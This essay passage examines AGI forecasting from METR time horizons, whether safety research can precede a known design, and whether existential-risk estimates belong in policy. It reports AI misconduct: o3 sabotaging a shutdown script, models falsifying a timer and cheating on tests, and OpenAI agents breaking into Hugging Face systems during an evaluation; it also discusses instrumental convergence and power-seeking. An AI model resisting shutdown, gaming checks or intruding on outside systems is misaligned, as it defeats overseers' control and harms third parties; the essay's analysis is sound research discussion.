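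A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. The system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Length predicts success fairly well across the whole suite, but success on any particular task also depends heavily on other factors.

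### From a horizon to a date

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. If the present horizon is h, the target is H and the doubling time is D, the wait is

t = D × log2(H/h).

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose the target is a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. Counting from May 2026, that would take 13.5 months (to the middle of 2027) if the horizon doubles every four months, and 24 months (to the spring of 2028) if it doubles every seven. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000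 hours takes seven doublings.

| Present horizon | Months to 167 hours, D = 4 | Months to 167 hours, D = 7 | Months to 2,000 hours, D = 4 | Months to 2,000 hours, D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 17 | 30 | 32 | 55 |
| 16 hours | 13.5 | 24 | 28 | 49 |
| 55 hours | 6 | 11 | 21 | 36 |

The interval runs from about half of METR's central figure to more than three times it. With a four-month doubling time, the arrival dates implied by its two ends are only 11 months apart, whether the target is a month-long task or a year-long one. In general, if the true horizon is k times the estimate, the date moves by D × log2(k). So people who don't know where AI is now on this pathway can still say roughly when it will reach a given point, if the trend continues. An error in D is more serious because it multiplies the whole wait. An error in H can be any size, because nobody has established how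 long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as AGI.

The formula has passed one rough test. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A forecaster who assumed a seven-month doubling time would have expected a 16-hour horizon about 22 months later, in early 2027, but Mythos Preview reached it in about a year. The method was useful, but its forecast was about ten months too late because the horizon grew faster than its long-run average.

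*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes the same kind of projection for targets of 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours. It repeats the fit 10,000 times with random selections of the models on the chart to see how much the result depends on which models are included. The paper acknowledges that the resulting bands omit any uncertainty in METR's tasks, and it excludes models with horizons above 16 hours.

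### Whether the present horizon is known

METR says that the task suite it used for Mythos Preview can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, and none takes much more than 30 hours. A model that can do nearly all the tasks might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, so the figure for Mythos Preview is closer to a lower bound than an estimate. A 167-hour target is also more than five times as long as any task in the suite.

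The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons allowing for errors in these times. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that stretches all the times equally doesn't change their ratios. A bias that grows with task difficulty could affect the doubling time more. If METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, the long tasks are longer than the data indicate, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

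Nguyen and Fithian found a less obvious problem with METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In their reanalysis this is roughly true except between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult than shorter ones. Going from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why the assumption should hold for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, a small improvement could carry a model from tasks of a few days to tasks of a month. If it rises steeply there, horizons could stall while models keep getting better.

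Models are getting harder to measure even as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 METR could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. In November METR extended its chart with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate indirectly that the most powerful available models have a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, it is close to what a four-month doubling time predicts for late 2026, and at that rate models would reach a horizon of one working month in about nine months.

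All of these figures depend on accepting a success rate of one half. If GPT-5's gap between the two rates is typical, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about ten months after the 50% horizon does, at a four-month doubling time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considers a simple explanation of the gap. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however long it has been working, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

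2^(−t/h).

This is LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, applied to minutes instead of tokens. It implies that the 99% horizon is only 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or 14 minutes for a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Raising the 99% horizon to 16 hours would take another six doublings, or two years at four months each. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, but it expects the trend at high reliability to look similar. The wait therefore depends on the work, and would be longer for a hospital than for a programmer who can test the result and may accept an agent that fails half the time.

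### Whether the trend will continue

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's horizons, but it did not assume a constant doubling time. It gave a good deal of weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes D, then n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1,

which can never exceed 10D. With D at four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, whatever it is today. An AI that could manage only one-second tasks would reach a working year in 36 months, and one that can already manage 16 hours would take 21. On a steady trend those waits would be 91 and 28 months. The curve makes AI's present position almost irrelevant, which ought to worry anyone who uses the model as evidence that AI is already close.

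titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, attacked the model at length. titotal, a computational physicist, wanted either a strong conceptual justification for the curve or a demonstration that it fits existing data, and found neither. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, released an updated version shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal held that most of the objections still applied. Another writer had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, and had still missed several of the faults that titotal found.

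The forecasters defended the model as the least bad available and said that publishing it had let people like titotal find its faults. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* adds that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Both points are fair reasons to publish a model, but they don't justify trusting its dates. The best available model can still be poor, and a forecaster who knows this should give a wider range.

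The data do not settle the shape of the curve. In March 2025 METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which also becomes infinite at a finite date. Horizons have grown faster since then, as the superexponential curve predicts, but a one-time drop in the doubling time from seven months to four would look much the same. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a commenter under tdo's post took its 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the curve, which predicted four hours by the end of that year. The writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. The curve was a few months early, about as early as *AI 2027* was on its other measurable predictions.

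Progress may accelerate further because AI now helps to build AI. METR spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If horizon growth sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two months, and horizons would reach a working month in seven months instead of 13.5. However, the four-month figure may already include some of that speed-up, in which case applying the whole factor would count it twice.

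Outsiders cannot check the finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

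Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Drawing on the report, she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, her model had given a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. Most of that difference comes from the speed of progress, which her anchors did not measure. As she acknowledges by calling it naive, the extrapolation depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds.

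Others expect the trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only as fast as the budgets do, so the author expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If horizons went back to tripling every year, they would reach a working month about two years after Mythos Preview instead of one.

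### Whether the target is the right one

Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would cover only software tasks. If getting better at those tasks does not lead to general intelligence, using the trend to predict when AGI will arrive is another instance of the first-step fallacy. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most work lacks, and its task times are based on people new to a project. An employee who knows the project may be far quicker. If that employee needs only a tenth of the time, a system with a 16-hour horizon can do tasks that take the employee about an hour and a half. At a four-month doubling time, it would take another 13 months for the system to handle tasks that take the employee 16 hours.

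METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If every kind of work follows the same trend, these differences too would only delay AGI. Where AI's horizon is a thousand times shorter, it would catch up in ten doublings, or 40 months at the faster rate. But the method fails where the time a task takes humans doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for AI, because a horizon then means little. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relation between the two for questions about videos, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

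The largest gap may be between tasks that a computer can score and tasks that need judgement. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. A choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong, so it provides little to train on.

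Records from inside AI companies show that agents do much worse on real work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of under three hours on OpenAI's own work, less than a tenth of Todd's estimate for the benchmark. The type of task also made a large difference, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

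In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict, so he thinks the gap is widening.

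The gap is large, but a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam's point about growth is more damaging if it holds up, because a gap that keeps widening never closes. But five months is a short period, and OpenAI's figures for longer tasks show the opposite. In March its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. If the tasks were otherwise comparable, the length that agents could manage at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be improving quickly at long tasks while still failing at some short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request.

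### Multiplying the steps

Sceptics can also assume a pathway and estimate the chance of arrival along it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a demanding target, AI that does almost all useful work as cheaply as people do. It lists ten technical and political conditions that must all be met, and estimates the probability of each given that the earlier ones have been met. The product of these probabilities is 0.4%. Ten steps with a 58% chance each would give the same figure, so a very low answer does not require a low estimate for any one step.

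The multiplication is valid, because for any two events

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

But forecasters can easily set the conditional probabilities too low, because each success is evidence about the steps that remain. Suppose AGI requires ten steps, and a forecaster thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 26% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 58% chance. Yet the chance that all ten succeed is about half of 0.9^10, or 17%, which is about forty times the result of multiplying ten 58% chances together. The first success makes it more likely that the problem is easy, which raises the chance of the second step to 76%, and later steps get closer to 90%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders state their probabilities conditionally, but it is unclear whether they, or anyone, can imagine a world in which nine hard things have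 already gone right and adjust the tenth probability by enough.

Long lists of steps can also leave out alternative routes. If engineers have a 40% chance of completing a step by the expected method, and a 30% chance of finding another way when that fails, the step has a 58% chance overall. A forecaster who overlooks the second method underestimates that step by 18 percentage points. If the forecaster makes the same mistake on all ten steps and multiplies the results, the final estimate is about forty times too low. Defining each step by its result instead of its method avoids this, but the forecaster still has to think of routes nobody has tried.

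Dependence between steps can also make AGI less likely. Rapid progress may alarm people enough that they stop it. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown after AI agents carried out several hacking attacks. A list of steps can include the possibility that people stop progress, but extrapolating METR's horizons leaves it out. The 0.4% estimate also conflicts less with METR's trend than it seems to, because AI could do month-long software tasks in 2028 and still be unable to do most physical work cheaply in 2043.

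Estimating AGI's arrival date from a time horizon also involves multiplying probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the four-month trend lasts until AI can do a working year of software tasks, and a 30% chance that such an AI would amount to AGI. Their estimate should then be a 15% chance that AGI arrives on schedule by that route, about 28 months after May 2026, plus the chance they give to other routes. A sceptic who puts the second figure at 3% would get 1.5% from the same trend, without disputing any of METR's measurements.

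## Whether safety research can begin before the design is known

Littman's objection to safety research is about the design of the first AGI, so knowing when it will arrive would not resolve the objection. If safety measures depend on how a machine works, and nobody knows how the first AGI will work, people who devise them today are wasting their time.

### Airbags, Mars and cats

Littman objects only to work on specific mechanisms in his full remark about airbags, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reproduce, and allows that "raising awareness and scoping out possibilities is fine". In *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast from the Canadian research institute Amii, he still held that people, not programs, are in charge.

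Ng wrote in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that worrying about evil superintelligence today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars when nobody has landed there. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that overpopulation there might become a pressing problem in hundreds of years. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he also saw "no clear path" by which AI could become sentient and thought it might take hundreds or thousands of years. The comparison depends mostly on that forecast, so it has little force for someone who expects AGI in twenty years.

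LeCun's version is closer to Littman's. In 2023 he called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone has a design for a system that can rival a cat at learning, as reported in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He has also compared work on controlling superhuman AI to work on turbojet safety in 1920. In the post quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he says he expects people to make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they did with cars and aeroplanes, and that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. Gradual refinement depends on that last claim, since people can learn from accidents only if they survive them, but the claim is about a machine that, by his own account, nobody has a design for.

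Littman had a separate complaint that would stand even if the design were known. He told Kaufman that safety researchers, including those at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were making deductions that were consistent with each other but untested against the world. Since nobody could tell whether this was progress, he thought it probably wasn't. The complaint fits his general view of intelligence. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he says that anything short of the real world is "excellent for proposing possible solutions but not sufficient to evaluate them".

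In a follow-up email, reproduced in *Conversation with Michael Littman*, he added that physicists can work out the structure of distant galaxies because they know how gravity and energy behave, but that intelligence isn't a physical quantity of that kind. As an example, he called it an unsubstantiated leap to think that more raw computation would give much more of whatever is powerful about intelligence. More computation has since contributed a great deal to the abilities of language models, which weakens his example but doesn't affect his demand for tests.

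### What people can know without a design

Aircraft safety is a fair test of the first premise, since LeCun chose the comparison. From the 1850s the German engineer August Wöhler tested railway axles and found that a load far too small to break metal at once can break it after many thousands of repetitions. This effect, called fatigue, also applies to aeroplanes, which nobody had yet built. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight because repeatedly pressurising the cabin had cracked the metal. The Comet's engineers knew about fatigue and had tested for it, but they underestimated the stress around openings in the cabin. They could learn from Wöhler's work what sort of failure to look for, but they needed tests on the actual aircraft to find out where it would happen.

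Szilard's chain reaction shows the same division more exactly. If each reaction sets off k more on average, then after g generations one reaction has become

k^g.

Anyone who accepted Szilard's idea in 1934 could see that the outcome depends on k, the average number of further reactions each reaction causes. Whichever element turned out to sustain the reaction, it would die out if k were below 1 and grow without limit if k were above 1. With k at 1.01, the number of reactions grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations, so every reactor would need a way to hold k close to 1. But nobody could have said whether a human operator would be quick enough. In a graphite reactor, a generation takes roughly a thousandth of a second, which seems too fast for a person to control. In 1939 physicists discovered that a small share of the neutrons from fission come out seconds late, which slows the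 reaction enough to control it, provided that k is only very slightly above 1.

Researchers can therefore specify a safety requirement before the design is known, but they usually can't work out the mechanism that meets it until afterwards. Littman is right about mechanisms, but the sceptics' premise is false if it also covers requirements.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Ng's Mars comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). He pointed out that companies already devote huge resources to making AI more capable, whereas nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He thought a better analogy was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This is a good reply, but it relies on the fact that travellers need air whichever spaceship they take, and people disagree about what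 the equivalent of air is for AGI.

### Aims that would suit almost any goal

The best-known candidate for such a requirement comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) that certain tendencies will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The published paper (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself and acquires resources without regard for anyone's safety, although nobody programmed it to do any of this.

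Suppose the robot picks whichever action leads to the most expected wins. It can't win games while it is switched off, so if it knows about the switch and can easily protect it, it expects to win more by doing so. More computing power would also help it win. Very few goals are better served by being switched off or having fewer resources, so the same reasoning applies to nearly any other goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the conclusion that matters for Littman's argument, which is that someone who knows nothing about a minimally rational agent's ultimate goals can still predict some of its intermediate ones.

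In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind. A small example gives the idea. An agent can either let itself be shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes, and in 18 of them the favourite is one of the three that require staying on. So three-quarters of the possible goals favour staying on, and if n outcomes are open to a running system the share is

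n/(n + 1).

This share is a proportion of possible goals, though, and developers do not choose goals at random. It does not measure how likely a particular kind of training is to produce a goal that favours staying on.

Even in theory, an agent can sometimes benefit from changing its own goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes one that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it.

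Omohundro's phrase "of any design" is too strong. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that on his account we should fear even simple chess algorithms. Deep Blue never resisted being switched off, because its only actions were chess moves and it represented only the board, not its off switch. Omohundro's argument applies to a system that represents itself and its surroundings, chooses actions by their predicted results and can act on more than a chessboard. That leaves out many designs, possibly including a language model that only predicts text.

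LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, objects that AI never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. But Omohundro's robot has no such instinct, and protects its switch only because it can't play chess when turned off. His argument applies especially directly to the world-model system that LeCun favours, because that system plans by predicting results. LeCun's 2022 paper gives the system some built-in objectives that learning cannot alter, and he has since suggested using such objectives as guardrails, which would be a safety mechanism for a machine nobody has built.

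A more serious objection grants that the agent has goals. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Suppose that seizing power would bring an agent a gain g on some of its goals and a loss c on others. The agent will do it only if

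g > c.

Instrumental convergence shows that g is usually above zero. The conclusion that AI will disempower humanity also requires c to be small, meaning that developers will build systems that care very little about what happens to people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that the argument needs substantial extra assumptions to show that shutting AI down will be catastrophically difficult.

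Experiments have begun to provide evidence about the size of c. In May 2025, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 had interfered with a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test on other models with a clearer instruction that the shutdown took priority over the task, and the resistance disappeared. This looks more like confusion about instructions than a drive to survive. Still, without Omohundro's argument, researchers might not have thought to run the test.

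### Studying the systems that exist

Researchers can also look for problems in current systems that seem likely to recur in later ones. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed five, with a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cheat on the measure used to judge its cleaning. It might face tasks whose results people cannot check often enough. It might do damage while experimenting, or behave badly in a building unlike the one where it trained.

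Littman had only skimmed the paper when Kaufman asked about it. He thought getting better at specifying what people care about was a great research problem, and he was working on it himself. But he saw no long-term value for safety in it, because nobody knew what AGI would look like. Kaufman then asked what he would work on if AGI needed only more engineering on current techniques. This was so far from what Littman believed that he struggled to imagine it. He guessed that loss of control still wouldn't be among the most urgent problems, but he wasn't at all sure.

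The value of this kind of research therefore depends partly on how much AGI will resemble the systems people study now. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant guessed that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look very different from a system designed for safety from the beginning. That description fits the leading systems of 2026 fairly well.

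Research can also outlive the design it began with. In June 2017, a month before Littman spoke to Kaufman, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, published a way to train a system on human preferences. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to give each clip a score r so that

P(person prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

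and the system then trains to raise its score. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which would be very hard to specify in code. The researchers were working with Atari games and simulated robots. Five years later OpenAI used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

This is the best counterexample to the claim that nobody can do useful safety work before the design is known. The researchers did not know that their method would be used to train chatbots, but it worked for that too. Littman could fairly answer that ChatGPT isn't AGI, and that he had already praised this sort of work as useful today. But he would then have to explain why a method that still worked after one large change of design should be worthless after the next.

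### Reward hacking

The cheating robot problem in the 2016 paper is known as reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may shut its eyes. Thorstad describes a similar case from a year later, in which designers rewarded a simulated agent for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of part of the red brick, and it learned to turn the brick instead of stacking it.

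Neither case shows much foresight. Safety researchers built the tomato garden to demonstrate the problem. The phenomenon was also older than the paper. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program to play Nintendo games, and when it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. Amodei and colleagues did make one riskier claim, that reward hacking would become more likely as agents and the strategies available to them grew more complicated. One could reasonably have expected the opposite. Thorstad argues that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal.

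In June 2025 METR reported that recent models were hacking its tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, was told to make a program run faster and instead tampered with the timer so that the program appeared fast. A far more serious case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. In August METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. In both cases very capable systems attended to the score in ways their developers had not intended. However, studying a scorer is not quite the same as cheating it, and inferring an AI agent's motives from records of its behaviour and reasoning is uncertain.

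So the riskier claim has held up in kinds of systems that did not exist in 2016. But early research did not solve the problem, and preference training is itself vulnerable to it. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

### Whether machines would understand wishes

Critics of early safety research often say that researchers expected machines to misunderstand what people want. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever future its user specifies. The user wants his elderly mother out of a burning building and asks for her to be further from its centre, which an explosion could achieve. The device avoids futures in which the user presses its Regret Button, so a burning beam kills him as he reaches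 for it. GPT-4 would have suggested calling the fire brigade if given a request like this.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) accepts that MIRI's researchers always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and always thought that making it care about them would be difficult. But he argues that they expected it would also be difficult to obtain a usable function that rates outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. He says GPT-4 came close to supplying one, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and generally get a sensible answer. He therefore thinks MIRI should have become more optimistic.

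He has some good evidence. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, called the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed the point, because getting an AI to prefer what people will approve of is a different problem from predicting it. He said progress on prediction should no more encourage safety researchers than smoother ball bearings should encourage someone building a perpetual motion machine. In his argument, the complexity of human wishes mattered because it made the preferences that engineers had to give the AI so intricate. MIRI's Rob Bensinger had drawn the same distinction in 2013, before GPT-4 appeared, in an essay called "The genie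 knows, but doesn't care".

Yudkowsky is right to reject the crude charge that MIRI thought superintelligent machines would be too stupid to understand people. But he did misjudge the order of events. In 2010, when somebody wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", Yudkowsky replied "Well said". Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither of them predicted that AI would handle language so well so early, and that this changed some of their models. The mistake matters because they had not planned for years in which people could study, question and train systems that understood ordinary instructions but could not yet outwit them.

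People still disagree about how much an AI's understanding of human values helps in making it care about them. One reader objected to Barnett that a program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody would call this progress on safety. Others replied that a language model is much faster than a stranger and can be part of the system that makes the decision. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that knowing what "honesty" means doesn't make a system honest, but that a system that learns the concept early in its development is more likely to end up with motives built around it. Natural selection couldn't build human motives around the concept of genetic fitness in this way, because none of our ancestors had that concept.

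Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if its only goal were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no, on sensible moral grounds. This is decent evidence of understanding, but weaker evidence of how an agent behaves while working on a task. METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating on a test matched what the user had intended, and it answered no every time. The model knew what the user wanted and had done something else. Yudkowsky's distinction predicts that this can happen. But the cheating consisted of falsifying a timer, which is far less serious than harming people, and Thorstad is right that no known case comes near the degree of indifference that the argument about disempowering humanity requires.

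### Counting hits and misses

Picking out only the hits from this history would make early safety research look more successful than it was. Suppose researchers made 200 conjectures, of which 40 came true, and people now remember half of the hits but only a tenth of the misses. They remember 20 hits and 16 misses, so the field seems to have been right 56% of the time when the true figure was 20%. People also remember their misses as less wrong than they were. One reader of Barnett's post noticed how defensively people denied ever having held beliefs that GPT-4 contradicted, and suspected that he did the same.

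A list fixed in advance is harder to distort in hindsight. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed five problems in 2016, and on a rough count most of them turned out to matter for language-model agents. Reward hacking and unwanted side effects plainly did, as did the difficulty of supervising work that people lack the time or skill to check. Damage done while experimenting mattered less as long as models learned mainly from stored text. But the paper listed problems that were already visible in small systems, so they were more likely to prove relevant than problems derived by reasoning about superintelligence from first principles.

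That second kind of work has a poorer record, as Littman expected. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Some people who support the field share Littman's unease about unchecked deductions. Garfinkel wanted AI safety research to expand, but in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* he says he would need much better analysis of those arguments before telling people to drop other good work for safety research.

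If Littman meant that no useful work is possible before the design is known, preference training alone is enough to show he was wrong, however many failures people have forgotten. But he may have meant only that most such work will be wasted. A handful of remembered successes can't disprove that, and nobody has compiled the full list of attempts that would settle it.

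## Whether to act on probabilities this uncertain

Even if early safety research can succeed, it costs money, and restrictions on AI would cost far more. Whether either is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the harm is. Policy debates usually focus on the chance of an existential catastrophe, in which AI makes humanity extinct or permanently ruins its prospects. That chance is harder to estimate than the arrival of AGI, because a forecaster also has to judge what AGI would do and how people would respond. Many people have published estimates anyway, and some critics think governments should ignore them.

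### The case against using the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They do not object to researchers forecasting AI risk or to companies using the results. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification that does not rely on controversial beliefs reasonable people can reject. They consider three ways of justifying a probability and argue that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

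An inductive estimate uses records of similar events. Car insurers predict accidents from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. None of these indicates how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. The reference-class problem is worse here than it was for Davidson, who could at least list scientific fields that had reached ambitious goals.

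A deductive estimate uses a theory of how the event comes about. This works for asteroids. Observers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and the relation between size and frequency lets them calculate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasts based on the brain's computing power rest on much weaker assumptions, and they don't cover loss of control.

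That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The gap remained after months of debate. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found ordinary speculation that was not based on quantitative models.

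Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, which might otherwise be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement, can't show whether that forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the more accurate one to be 95% likely to score better under a common scoring rule.

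That number is so large mostly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck outweighs the difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, about a thousand with true probabilities spread evenly below 1% would be enough. The second forecaster would expect ten to happen, and only about five would. Exaggeration is therefore detectable wherever there are many rare events to forecast, such as floods or bankruptcies. But someone who forecasts floods well may have no special insight into AI, so the objection still holds for extinction.

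The strongest reply is that governments can't avoid making such judgements. Aryeh Englander commented on the essay that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people who debate policy already rely on unstated forecasts. Stating them at least lets others see what a policy assumes. Hickman (2024) also argues, in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, that assigning probabilities to rare and unique events is useful for policy.

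Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable for a ban or a licence, but it has less force against funding research. People who would bear the risk can also object that nobody justified that risk to them.

### How "if" turns into "then"

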